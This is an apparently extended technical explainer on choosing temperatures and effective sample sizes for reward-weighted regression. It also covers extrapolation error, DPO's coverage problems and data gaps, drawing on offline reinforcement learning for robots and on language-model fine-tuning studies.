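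### What β = 5 meant in the NVIDIA test

In the test by Hu and colleagues, where RWR came last, the scores had a standard deviation of 1 and the temperature was 5. If the scores were roughly normal, these settings correspond to the first row of the table. The effective share was 96%, and the target's average score was only 0.2 standard deviations above the log's. A response one standard deviation above average had a weight of 1.22, compared with 0.82 for one equally far below, so the model was imitating good and bad responses almost equally. This is a calculation from the published settings, and Hu and colleagues did not report it.

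By the same calculation, the filtering favoured good responses more strongly than RWR did. Keeping only the above-average responses raises the mean score by 0.8 standard deviations, and RWR would have needed $\beta = 1.25$ to match that. A lower temperature might still not have been enough for RWR, because GPT-4 also rated the filtering model below the SFT model.

Exponential weights have an advantage over filtering when the temperature suits the scores. With $\beta = 1.2\sigma$, the effective share is 50%, the same as for filtering at the mean. The gain is slightly larger than with filtering, at 0.83 standard deviations, and the KL divergence is half as large, at 0.35 nats instead of 0.69.

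### An adaptive temperature from 2007

Peters and Schaal did not choose a fixed temperature for their robot arms. Their weight is $\tau \exp(-\tau r)$, where $r$ is a cost and $\tau = 1/\beta$. The factor $\tau$ in front keeps the total area under the weight function constant, which stops the algorithm from improving its objective just by making all the weights equal. After each round, the algorithm picks the $\tau$ that maximises the weighted sum of the log weights, which gives

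$$\beta_{k+1} = \frac{\sum_i u_{\tau_k}(r_i)\, r_i}{\sum_i u_{\tau_k}(r_i)}$$

The new temperature is the weighted average cost of the recorded commands. Early in training, most commands have high costs, so the temperature is high and many of them receive substantial weight. As the policy improves, the costs and the temperature fall, and the weighting favours the best commands more sharply.

Peters and Schaal compared this rule with a fixed temperature on a toy problem with one-dimensional situations and actions and a linear policy. Learning converged about four times as fast with the adaptive temperature, which also helped avoid local minima. On the simulated arms, each local controller had its own adaptive temperature, so high costs in one region did not set the temperature where costs were low.

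The rule works less well on a fixed log. In the earlier example of three torques with costs of 1, 0 and 3, the temperature falls from $\beta = 1$ to 0.36 and then to 0.06, and the effective sample size falls from 1.8 to 1.1 and then to almost 1. Without new commands in each round, an offline learner would only apply ever sharper weights to the same examples.

The rule also depends on where zero lies on the cost scale. If every cost in the example were 10 higher, the best torque would be the same, but the next temperature would be 10.4 instead of 0.36. Effort has a natural zero but a reward model's scores do not, so the temperature this rule set for a language model would be largely arbitrary.

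### Setting a limit on the KL divergence instead

Relative entropy policy search, a robotics method from 2010 that Peng and colleagues describe as one of the closest relatives of AWR, starts from a limit $\varepsilon$ on the KL divergence and adjusts the temperature to meet it. For the constrained problem behind AWR, the right temperature is the one that minimises

$$\beta\varepsilon + \beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[\exp(A/\beta)\big]$$

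If the advantages are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, limiting the KL divergence between the reweighted and original data to $\varepsilon$ gives a temperature of $\beta = \sigma/\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$. With a limit of 0.5 nats, $\beta = \sigma$ and the effective sample size is 37% of the dataset.

This approach suits reward models better. Adding a constant to all the scores does not change the solution, and multiplying them all by 10 also multiplies the temperature by 10, so the weights stay the same. Unlike a fixed temperature, a limit of 0.5 nats therefore has the same meaning for every reward model.

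### A fixed temperature with a cap on the weights

Peng and colleagues simplified this again. They found that a constant temperature also worked and used $\beta = 0.05$ in all their experiments. They trained with stochastic gradient descent with momentum, where an example's contribution to the update is proportional to its weight. With this temperature, some weights became so large that the gradients could explode, so they capped every weight at 20.

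At such a low temperature, the cap can matter more than $\beta$. DAR, the online method of He and colleagues, used the same temperature and cap in its helpfulness tests, where advantages had a standard deviation of 1. Without a cap, one or two responses would receive almost all the weight. With the cap, about 44% of normally distributed advantages reach the maximum weight and the effective share is 47%, ignoring DAR's correction for the starting model.

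Once a good response and an excellent one both reach the cap, they get the same weight in training. This may matter little if the reward model is noisy, because the highest scores are the most likely to be overestimates.

### When few examples dominate

Park and colleagues illustrate the danger by noting that an example with a weight of $e^{10}$ has about 3,000 times the influence of one with a weight of $e^2$. They measured the effect on the simulated ant in a maze, using their smallest dataset, of 100,000 steps. At an inverse temperature of 3 ($\beta \approx 0.33$), AWR severely overfitted, and its training and held-out losses moved far apart. The policy gradient, which does not weight the examples, did not have this problem.

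The same thing can happen when developers fine-tune a language model. If a response scores three standard deviations above average, its weight at $\beta = \sigma/2$ is 55 times the average weight, so one pass through the log trains the model on that response roughly as much as 55 unweighted passes would. At $\beta = \sigma$, its weight is 12 times the average.

A low temperature also cannot make up for a log of mostly poor behaviour. On the walker task with data from exploratory policies, Park and colleagues lowered $\beta$ to 0.01, and AWR still did badly.

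Sometimes something other than noisy weights limits a policy's performance. *Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cetin, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2024) studied AWAC, a method similar to AWR but with a learned $Q$, on datasets that mixed behaviour from several tasks. AWAC divides each weight by the sum of the weights in the current batch. This biases the estimate, because an example's weight depends on which others are in the batch. In a batch of two, an example with a raw weight of 20 gets 95% of the total if the other's raw weight is 1, but only 50% if it is also 20. In a batch of one, every example gets a weight of 1 and the method becomes plain imitation.

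To remove the bias, Cetin and colleagues drew examples with probability proportional to $\exp(A/\beta)$ and gave each one the same weight in the loss. With large networks, this did about as well as AWAC, with a total score of 365 against 368. A score of 400 would match the best recorded attempts. The variance of the weights was therefore not the main problem.

Network size mattered much more. With the usual small networks, AWAC's total fell from 356 on data from the target task to 276 when data from other tasks was added. With larger networks, its total on the mixed data was 356. Language models are far larger than any of these networks, so varied data may affect them less, but a large model can also memorise a few heavily weighted responses more easily.

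Cetin and colleagues tested several temperatures for every task, for both AWAC and implicit Q-learning, and kept the settings with the highest return. This tuning requires running each trained policy, which is easy in a simulator but slow and risky on a real robot. It is fairly easy for a language model. Developers can train at a few temperatures, generate responses to new prompts and have a separate reward model or human reviewers compare them.

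### A recipe from a clothes-folding contest

*Learning to Fold* (Larchenko, 2026) describes a robot system that combined several of these ideas. The system was entered in the LeHome Challenge 2026, where two robot arms had to fold shirts and trousers. It came first of 62 teams in the simulation round, with a success rate of 79.6%, and second in the final on a physical robot. Its policy was a large pretrained model that turns camera images into movements.

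Larchenko divided all the advantages by a single standard deviation, limited them to between −2 and 2, and sampled each recorded frame with probability

$$P(i) \propto \exp\big(\mathrm{clip}(A_i, -2, 2)\big)$$

This amounts to a temperature of one standard deviation with limits at both ends. The best frames were sampled about 55 times as often as the worst, but no more than about five times as often as the average frame. Sampling also saved computation, because the system rarely loaded and processed images from poor frames. To strengthen the preference for neat folds, Larchenko added 0.3 to the advantage of every frame in the tidiest fifth of successful attempts for each garment. This made those frames about 35% more likely to be sampled, unless they had already reached the upper limit.

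The effective share under this rule is close to those of DAR and simple filtering. The table assumes that scores or advantages are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. All the figures are calculated from the settings and are not reported results.

| Rule | Effective share | Gain in mean score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RWR at NVIDIA, β = 5 | 96% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
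| Filtering at the mean | 50% | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| DAR, β = 0.05, weights capped at 20 | 47% | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Larchenko, β = 1, advantages limited to ±2 | 49% | 0.89 | 0.41 |

So the three rules each use about half the data, though they look very different. Larchenko's rule has the largest gain and a smaller KL divergence than filtering or DAR, because it still distinguishes good frames from very good ones, up to two standard deviations.

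The contest result does not show that this temperature was the best choice. Larchenko calls the report an engineering case study and ran no controlled comparisons. The system also collected new attempts throughout training and used the advantage as an input to the policy, so the sampling rule accounts for only part of the result.

### A temperature sweep on language model agents

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (Zhen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides one direct test on language models. The agents carried out science experiments and household tasks in text-based simulations. A single model chose each subtask and action and kept a short summary of progress. It first imitated expert demonstrations, then trained offline with advantages from implicit Q-learning and weights of $\exp(A/\beta)$.

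Of the temperatures Zhen and colleagues tried, 0.95 gave the best final performance, and both lower and higher values did worse. The published settings list $\beta$ as 1, but the difference hardly matters.

These weights were mild because the rewards for completing a task or a subtask add up to at most 1. Even an action that turned certain failure into certain success would have only about three times the weight of an action with no effect. If the advantages had a standard deviation of 0.3, the effective share would be about 90%.

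That is almost as close to plain imitation as the NVIDIA run, yet the agents did well, probably because most of their log was worth imitating. A third of it was expert demonstrations, and only about a quarter of the other attempts had failed. The NVIDIA log included rejected responses, which were not worth imitating. A high temperature does less harm when the log is good, so the best value from this sweep may not suit a log of mixed quality.

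### Effective sample size in off-policy training

Language model researchers have recently begun to control the effective sample size directly, though for a different kind of weight. To save time, many training systems let one copy of the model keep generating responses while another copy learns from them. The responses therefore come from a slightly outdated policy $\mu$, and training corrects for this with the importance ratio $\pi(y \mid x)/\mu(y \mid x)$. This ratio measures how much more likely the response has become under the current policy, not how good it is, and it becomes extreme for long responses.

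Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems with responses from a policy up to ten updates old. Even with the weights capped at 8, the effective sample size fell, then the KL divergence between the two policies shot up and accuracy dropped sharply. To prevent this, they multiplied the learning rate by the square root of the effective share, relative to its value in on-policy training, so the model takes smaller steps when a few responses dominate the batch. Together with a new baseline, this kept training stable with responses up to 128 updates old. On a maths task with tools, the method matched the accuracy of ordinary on-policy training in 42 hours instead of 105.

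*Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (Mohajer Hamidi, Behdin and colleagues, 2026) changes the weights instead of the learning rate, raising each importance ratio to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. For each prompt, a simple search finds the largest $\alpha$ at which the effective sample size reaches a chosen minimum. The search always succeeds, because the effective sample size rises steadily as $\alpha$ falls and all the weights are equal at $\alpha = 0$. Trained on responses 32 updates old, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 44.4% on five maths benchmarks, compared with 42.3% for the best alternative. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the averages were 18.5% and 16.2%.

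The same search would work for reward weights. Raising $\exp(r/\beta)$ to the power $\alpha$ gives $\exp(\alpha r/\beta)$, which is the weight at a temperature of $\beta/\alpha$, so searching for the right power is the same as searching for the right temperature. The benchmark results carry over less easily, because a very large importance ratio mostly adds noise, whereas a very large reward weight may mark an excellent response.

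Reward weights are also easier to control than importance ratios, which change with every update, so a training run that starts well can collapse later. In offline RWR, the scores and temperature are fixed in advance, and so is the effective sample size of the log. Developers can therefore check it once, before training. Methods that combine both kinds of weight, such as A-LoL in its full form, would still need monitoring during training.

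### Choosing a temperature for a language model

The most useful remedy to take from this work is to choose the effective share first and let it determine the temperature. For normally distributed scores with the prompt's average removed, the temperature is

$$\beta = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\ln(n/n_{\mathrm{eff}})}}$$

An effective share of one half requires $\beta = 1.2\sigma$, and a share of one tenth requires $0.66\sigma$. For other distributions, developers can find the temperature with the kind of search that Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues use. A limit on the KL divergence would work equally well.

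It seems safer to set one temperature this way for the whole log than to set one for each prompt. Suppose two responses to a prompt score 1.00 and 1.02, a difference that is probably noise. To reach a KL divergence of 0.5 nats on this prompt alone, the temperature would have to fall to about 0.007, and the second response would get 20 times the weight of the first. With one temperature for the whole log, the two responses would have nearly equal weights. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues avoid this problem in their setting because they only make the weights more even.

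Caps and weighted sampling transfer to language models with little change. Sampling is simpler in offline RWR than in robotics because the probabilities never change. In robotics, the value estimates keep changing during training, so Cetin and colleagues needed a special data structure to keep the probabilities up to date. Developers who prefer to weight the loss should divide each weight by the average over the whole log, not over each batch. Long responses often limit a batch to a few examples, and normalising within such small batches would cancel much of the weighting.

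The smallest safe effective share is harder to determine. A pretrained model needs fewer examples than a robot policy that starts from scratch. Du and colleagues' method VAR, for example, learned from 8,500 samples. This suggests language models could tolerate lower temperatures if the log is large. But lower temperatures also give more influence to errors in the reward model, and pretraining does not protect against those. An effective share of about one half is a reasonable starting point, and a held-out part of the log can show when the model begins to memorise the most heavily weighted responses.

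## Gaps in what the data cover

A log can lack actions, such as lifting a cup by its handle, or situations, such as a cup lying on its side. Weighted regression never favours actions nobody tried, which makes it cautious but also prevents it from discovering that an untried action is better. It has no similar safeguard for missing situations, where the policy can only generalise from the recorded ones. The caution about missing actions also applies to language models and gives weighted regression an advantage over DPO. Missing situations seem to matter less for single responses than for robots, but language model agents that work over many turns face much the same problem as robots.

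### Choosing the action with the highest estimate

Many offline methods train a network to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the average return after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and then choose the action with the highest estimate. The network also produces estimates for actions that aren't in the dataset, where there are no data to correct its errors. Choosing the highest estimate favours overestimated actions, and the overestimate tends to grow with the number of actions. If ten actions are all worth 0 and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the highest estimate averages about 1.5. With 128,000 actions, the size of Llama 3's vocabulary, it averages about 4.4.

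*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) calls these mistakes about unfamiliar actions extrapolation error. Online training corrects an overestimate when the policy tries the action and gets a poor return, but offline training can't test the action, so the wrong estimate remains.

Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated this with two copies of one algorithm on a simulated hopping robot. One copy controlled the robot for a million steps, and both learned from those steps. The second copy, which never controlled the robot, did much worse in every trial. In another test, this second copy was trained on a million steps by a trained expert, which should have been ideal data. It soon switched to actions the expert had not taken, its value estimates grew out of control, and it failed to learn the task.

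*Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) reports the same failure with expert data on the HalfCheetah task. The policy's real returns were negative while its estimates were extremely high, and more data did not help. The paper explains that errors accumulate because the training target for an action is its immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the highest estimate in the next situation, so one overestimate spreads to all the actions that lead to it. If each round of training adds an error of $\delta$, the total can approach $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100\,\delta$ at $\gamma = 0.99$.

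The problem also occurs when the list of actions is finite. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested offline methods on Atari games, where the player chooses from a short list of moves. Existing methods did worse than the policy that produced the data, and those with stable value estimates did best.

If a language model's entire response counts as one action, there is no next state from which errors could spread. But training still tends to favor actions whose value is overestimated. PPO, for instance, trains the policy toward responses that the reward model scores highly, including unusual text whose scores are too high.

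### What weighted regression avoids, and at what cost

Weighted regression avoids extrapolation error because it trains the policy only on recorded actions. The target policy cannot move far from the recorded frequencies either:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\mu(a \mid s)} = \frac{\exp(A(s,a)/\beta)}{Z(s)} \le \exp(\Delta/\beta)$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the highest and lowest advantage in that situation. If the scores of the responses to a prompt span 4 points and $\beta = 1$, no response can become more than 55 times as likely as it was in the log, and a missing response stays at zero.

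Kumar and colleagues warn that requiring a policy to stay close to the behaviour policy can be too strict. If the recorded actions were nearly random, a policy that must resemble them will also act nearly at random, even when the data clearly show which actions work. They therefore allow any policy that uses only reasonably common actions, whatever probabilities it gives them. Their error bound shows that a larger set of allowed policies is more likely to contain a good one, but also allows more error from actions the data cover poorly.

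At a low temperature, weighted regression comes close to this more flexible rule. Suppose the behaviour policy chose equally often among ten actions, one with a reward of 1 and the rest with a reward of 0. The target policy chooses the good action 23% of the time at a temperature of $\beta = 1$ and 94% of the time at $\beta = 0.2$. It can move far from random behaviour as long as the good action is in the log.

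### Two good movements and a bad one between them

The target policy contains only recorded actions, but the trained policy may produce others. Robot policies often represent motor commands with a normal distribution, which has a single peak. Suppose a post stands in front of a cup, and the log has equal numbers of successful reaches 1 unit to the left of the post's centre and 1 unit to the right. All earn the same reward, so they have the same weight at any temperature. The normal distribution that fits them best has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Its most likely command leads into the post, and if the post is 1 unit wide, 38% of the sampled commands hit it.

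Park and colleagues note that AWR's actions always lie within the convex hull of the recorded ones, which is the set of all their weighted averages. In the example, this set includes the collision as well as both successful reaches. In the walker task with exploratory data, AWR's actions stayed near the middle of the range, while the policy gradient's actions spread more widely.

The averaging comes from the direction of the KL divergence. Weighted regression minimizes the forward KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi)$, which forces the normal distribution to stretch over both reaches. PPO minimizes the reverse KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, and the best normal distribution then covers only one of them.

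### Do token probabilities remove the problem?

When choosing a single token, a language model can give "left" and "right" a probability of one half each and every other token zero. It then chooses the rest of the sentence based on the token it picked. Robot policies that represent motor commands as tokens can split probability between separate commands in the same way.

Over a whole response, a model can still blend two good answers into a bad one. Suppose half the logged solutions to a problem use $x$ for the price with tax and half use it for the price without tax. Every later step must use the same meaning as the first. A model that has only partly learned this may start with one meaning and finish with the other, even though no logged solution does this.

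*Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general reason to expect an imperfect fit. The target policy depends on a score for the whole response, but a language model chooses each token before it writes the rest. To match the target exactly, each token's probability would have to reflect the scores of all possible continuations. Ji and colleagues cite a proof that models of this kind cannot represent every such target. When the fit is imperfect, minimising the forward KL tends to leave too much probability on unlikely, poor responses.

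To test this, Ji and colleagues had the SFT model write several responses to each prompt, scored them with a reward model, and compared two losses on them. The first, a generalised form of DPO, approaches the forward KL as the number of responses grows, so it has the same objective as weighted regression with the correct division by $Z(x)$. The second, efficient exact optimization (EXO), approaches the reverse KL.

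When 2.8-billion-parameter models summarised Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred EXO's summaries to the SFT model's in 88.5% of comparisons, compared with 70% for generalised DPO and 77% for PPO. In a separate test on film reviews, generalised DPO got worse when the number of responses per prompt rose from four to eight, although more responses should have brought it closer to its goal.

These results suggest that the direction of the divergence also matters for language models, and that developers can change it without collecting new responses. The harm is milder than for the robot because a language model that gives too much probability to poor responses produces them only occasionally, while the robot's most likely movement is the collision. Developers can also lower the sampling temperature, which is separate from $\beta$, to make likely tokens even more likely during generation. Ji and colleagues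 already used a slightly reduced value of 0.8, so a small reduction does not eliminate the gap.

### How DPO can favour responses nobody compared

DPO has a different problem with missing responses. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, the reference policy gives each a probability of one third, and the data contain one comparison, in which A beat B. If $a$ and $b$ are the new probabilities of A and B, the DPO loss is

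$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \log\left(1 + (b/a)^{\beta}\right)$$

The probability of C does not appear in this loss. The table compares four policies at $\beta = 1$. The weighted regression policy uses assumed scores of 1 for A and 0 for B.

| Policy | A (preferred) | B (rejected) | C (not in the data) | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.69 |
| Mostly A | 0.900 | 0.009 | 0.091 | 0.01 |
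| Mostly C | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.899 | 0.01 |
| Weighted regression's target | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 | 0.31 |

The policies "mostly A" and "mostly C" both make A 100 times as likely as B, so they have the same DPO loss. Under "mostly C", however, even the preferred response is less likely than it was under the reference policy. The weighted regression loss, which is the weighted sum of the negative log probabilities of A and B, is much higher for "mostly C" (13.2) than for weighted regression's target policy (2.2).

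Weighted regression gives response C zero probability whether it is nonsense or the best of the three. The log contains no evidence about C's quality, so this amounts to treating any response missing from the log as a bad one.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this contrast. If a policy can result from training a reward model on the comparisons and then running PPO, it also minimises the DPO loss, but some policies that minimise the DPO loss cannot result from PPO. In the paper's example, the reference policy gives C zero probability. DPO can still reach probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 for A, B and C, while PPO cannot, because its KL penalty would be infinite. With the uniform reference policy above, PPO could also reach "mostly C", but only if the reward model scored C higher than A by about $2.2\beta$.

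The loss allows the bad solution, but training may not reach it. If each response has its own adjustable score, a DPO step raises A's score, lowers B's by the same amount and leaves C's unchanged. Starting from equal probabilities, training then moves most of the probability to A, and C keeps getting less likely. A language model, however, uses the same parameters for all responses, so training on A and B also changes C's score.

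*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows that this side effect can help. It describes three responses by two features, with values of (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and uses a policy whose scores are linear in the features. If people preferred the second response to the first, and the third is missing from the data, DPO separates the pair by shifting weight from the first feature to the second, which raises the third response's score most. By the time the preferred response is about seven times as likely as the rejected one, the missing response has a probability of 87%, and both recorded responses are less likely than at the start.

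If quality depends on these features in this way, the third response is the best, and DPO has made it the most likely even though it is not in the data. Otherwise, the same update may have made a bad response the most likely. Weighted regression can do neither on these data, because it never raises the third response above its initial probability of one third. With scores of 1 and 0 and $\beta = 1$, however, it makes the rejected response the most likely of the three, at 48%, because this simple policy can fit the two recorded responses only by shifting toward the first feature.

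### Signs of the problem in trained models

Xu and colleagues trained neural networks on a limited set of pairs in a small test with eight prompts and eight possible responses. DPO raised the probability of one uncompared response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also scored some uncompared responses too highly, but PPO's KL penalty largely kept the policy from giving them high probability.

They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on a dataset of safety comparisons. The model had learned from general instructions, so its own responses differed from those in the dataset. After DPO, 55% of its responses were safe, compared with 99.5% after PPO. When they first brought the model closer to the data by fine-tuning it on the dataset's safe responses, the figure after DPO rose to 72%.

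The most extreme result came from programming contests, where Xu and colleagues trained a 34-billion-parameter model on pairs of correct and incorrect programs supplied with the problems. The SFT model solved 15.2% of the test problems, the PPO model 22.4% and the DPO model none. Many of the DPO model's programs were meaningless fragments. Training could have caused this by moving probability to text outside the dataset, but Xu and colleagues did not measure where the probability went, and other training failures could produce similar output.

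Song and colleagues found that when they used DPO to train a 1.4-billion-parameter model to summarise posts, its KL divergence from the reference policy reached 45 nats. Adding a direct KL penalty, calculated on the model's own unscored responses, reduced this to 27 nats and raised the win rate from 42% to 46%. The DPO loss measures changes only on the recorded pairs, so it can miss large changes elsewhere.

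Weighted regression should be less prone to such drift, because its loss rises when probability moves from the recorded responses to unrecorded text. However, it keeps the model close to the recorded responses rather than to the reference policy.

### How much coverage do the guarantees need?

Researchers measure coverage by comparing a policy's probabilities with those of the behaviour policy:

$$C(\pi) = \max_{x,\,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}$$

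A coefficient of 10 means the policy gives no response more than ten times the probability it had in the data. Single-policy coverage requires a small coefficient only for the policy that training aims to match, usually the best one, while all-policy coverage requires it for every possible policy, including bad ones. A log of good answers can provide single-policy coverage, but all-policy coverage also requires nonsense answers, so that the data include evidence that they are bad.

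Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs all-policy coverage. If the reference policy gives even one response zero probability, some policy can fit the recorded rewards almost perfectly and still have an infinite KL divergence from the reference policy. Their bound on DPO's loss of performance is proportional to the all-policy coefficient times the square root of DPO's error on the data. This bound is useless for text because the coefficient is too large. There are more than $10^{510}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, so the reference policy must give at least one of them a probability below $10^{-510}$. A policy that always gives this response has a coefficient above $10^{510}$.

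Reward modelling followed by online training needs less coverage. If all scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, the best policy under the KL penalty is at most $2R/\beta$ nats from the reference policy, so the data only have to cover policies within that distance. This requirement can still be hard to meet, because a policy with a small KL divergence from the reference can make some responses vastly more probable. For example, if a policy gives a 10% probability to a response that the reference policy gives only $4 \times 10^{-18}$, the KL divergence is just 3.7 nats, but the probability ratio is more than $10^{16}$.

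*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) uses a chi-squared penalty, which grows with the ratio of the trained policy's probabilities to the reference policy's, rather than with the logarithm of that ratio. A DPO-style method with this penalty needs only single-policy coverage, but the guarantee assumes that the reference policy produced the data. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, point out that this is often false. UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset, contains responses from many models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities are not public.

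Their method, PEPO, needs no such information. It splits the comparisons into separate subsets and trains a DPO model on each. It then corrects the models' probabilities to make them comparable, takes the lowest one for each response, and rescales these so they add up to 1. A response is therefore likely only if none of the models gives it a very low probability. Suppose one model learned "mostly A" from the table and another "mostly C". Ignoring the correction, the lowest probabilities for A, B and C are 0.1, 0.001 and 0.091, which rescale to 52% for A and 47% for C. The unseen response, C, is still likely, but much less so than the 90% the second model gave it.

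Barla and colleagues prove that PEPO needs only single-policy coverage when the numbers of prompts and responses are finite and each response has its own probability. PEPO also did better than DPO in tests on models with 7 billion to 34 billion parameters, but it can take longer to generate a response when its models disagree.

These theorems do not deal with weighted regression, but the coverage coefficient of its target is at most $\exp(\Delta/\beta)$, so the log always covers the target to that extent. The log may still not cover a policy worth matching.

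Coverage also guarantees little if the policy is too simple. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three responses whose rewards are 1, 2 and 0, a uniform reference policy and unlimited accurate comparisons. The policy has one parameter, which can make either of the first two responses more likely only by making the other less likely. If most comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO makes the first more likely. The second response, the best of the three, then becomes less likely, and the average reward falls.

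RWR can fail in the same way. If the three responses make up 45%, 10% and 45% of the log, RWR at $\beta = 1$ also moves this policy toward the first response, and the average reward falls from 1 to about 0.91. A language model is far more flexible than this policy, but it has many fewer parameters than there are possible responses.

### When the reference policy supplies the data

Coverage is much less of a problem when the logged responses come from the reference policy itself. If all rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the best policy under the KL penalty satisfies

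$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \le e^{R/\beta}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

With $\beta = R/5$, the factor is 148. A response that the best policy gives 10% of the time must then have a reference probability of at least 0.07%, so it appears at least about once in every 1,500 reference responses. This holds no matter how many responses are possible.

*On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) works out how much data such a learner needs when each situation involves a single choice. Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, gives the result for reference data as

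$$n \sim \frac{K C}{\epsilon \max\{\epsilon, \beta\}}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $K$ is the number of possible actions, $C$ is the single-policy coefficient and $\epsilon$ is the acceptable loss. When $\epsilon$ is smaller than $\beta$, halving the acceptable loss only doubles the required data, whereas without the KL penalty it would quadruple them. For text, $K$ is so large that the formula has no direct use. Language models can learn anyway because they generalise from one response to similar ones, which the formula does not take into account.

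*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) gives a more optimistic result. If people compare responses from the reference policy, the expected loss from choosing the response that the fitted reward model ranks highest falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. The proof assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward and that the best response always beats the others by a fixed margin. The second assumption is strong for text, because changing a word or two often makes no difference to quality.

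These guarantees are possible partly because the target, which the data cover well, is only the best policy under the KL penalty. That policy may be far from the best possible one. As Kang notes, the penalty only reweights what the reference policy can already produce. If the reference policy gives a brilliant answer once in a billion responses, the best policy under the penalty, with the same factor of 148, gives it at most once in about seven million.

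Logs from other sources, such as the NVIDIA team's, may contain responses that were very unlikely under the SFT model. Weighted regression can still learn from these responses, and it may learn behavior that the reference policy would almost never produce, along with the writers' faults.

### Situations missing from the log

The gaps discussed so far are missing actions in situations that the log covers. If the situation itself is missing, weighted regression has no examples to weight, so the policy's behaviour there depends on how the network generalises from other situations. It may choose an action that suits those situations but not this one.

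Park and colleagues tested how much this matters with implicit Q-learning on six simulated tasks, including mazes, a kitchen and a robot hand. They trained a policy offline, then let it keep learning from its own attempts. Throughout, they measured how much its actions differed from an expert's in the training situations, in held-out situations from the same log, and in situations the policy itself reached.

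In many of the tasks, further training brought the policy's actions closer to the expert's only in situations that the policy itself reached, not in the recorded or held-out ones. How much its actions differed from the expert's in the situations it reached was also the best predictor of its performance. Park and colleagues conclude that offline methods may already be good at choosing actions in familiar situations, and that the unfamiliar situations they reach during use often limit them.

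Gaps in coverage affect what data developers should collect. Park and colleagues recorded expert policies with different amounts of random noise added to their actions. The noise made the actions worse but took the robot to a wider range of situations. Policies trained on the broader data generally performed better in a maze and on a task with a robot hand. A robot that learns only from perfect attempts sees few examples of how to recover from a mistake.

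Weighted regression may benefit less from broad data than other methods, because it needs a low temperature to favour the good actions among many poor ones, and this leaves few examples with much weight. With small datasets in the maze, AWR again made less use of the learned values than the policy gradient did.

### New prompts

For a language model that answers single prompts, a new prompt is the most obvious unseen situation. Errors do not build up across prompts as they can across a robot's movements, so performance depends on how well the model generalises to each prompt separately.

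Du and colleagues' VAR succeeded on conversations from a dataset it had not trained on, which suggests that pretraining helps with gaps in the data. Still, a log of polite everyday requests may teach a model little about how to respond to a dangerous one, and weighting examples by reward cannot make up for missing prompts.

Broad coverage is also easier to get for language models, because developers can collect varied prompts without making the responses worse. In Park and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the noise that brought the robot to new situations also made its recorded actions worse. There is therefore less reason to accept lower-quality data in return for broader coverage for single responses.

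### The model's own text

A language model chooses each token of a response based on the text so far. In training, the earlier part of the response comes from the log, but in use the model writes it. An early mistake can therefore lead to text unlike anything in the log, much as an error can move a robot arm into a position its training data don't cover.

How serious these gaps are depends on the source of the logged text. Text from the reference policy resembles what the model writes at the start of training, including its typical mistakes. If the text came from a stronger model, it may lack those mistakes. Their absence may be one reason Qwen3-4B got worse at school maths after imitating a stronger model's solutions, though Nikolich and colleagues' experiment does not separate it from other causes.

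Weighting the responses also changes this coverage. Suppose 30 of 100 logged solutions contain an early slip, and six of these recover and reach the correct answer. Of the other 70, 56 are correct. Keeping only correct solutions leaves 62, including the six recoveries. The model then trains on six examples of what to write after a slip instead of 30, but all six show a successful correction. The narrower data are better if six examples are enough to learn from. If no logged solution recovers, the filtered log contains no examples of what to write after a slip.

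### Agents that work over many turns

Agents that use tools or hold long conversations are the closest match to the robots in Park and colleagues' tests. Each mistake changes the situations that follow, and the agent often cannot undo it. For example, a wrong command can delete a file, and a confusing question can lead the user to change the subject. Broad data should help these agents too, especially if it includes attempts in which something goes wrong and the agent recovers. Zhen and colleagues' training data had some of this variety, because two thirds of their log consisted of attempts other than expert demonstrations.

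Liu's results show that data from the reference policy also provide weaker coverage when the outcomes of actions are uncertain. Suppose each step can earn a reward of up to 1, the effective number of steps $H$ is a tenth of $\beta$, and a sequence of events has a 1% chance under the best policy. If outcomes are certain, as when a model writes a single response, the sequence has at least a 0.9% chance under the reference policy. With uncertain outcomes, Liu's general bound guarantees only about 0.05%. This is a worst case, but it means an agent's log may need to be much larger to contain the same rare but important events.

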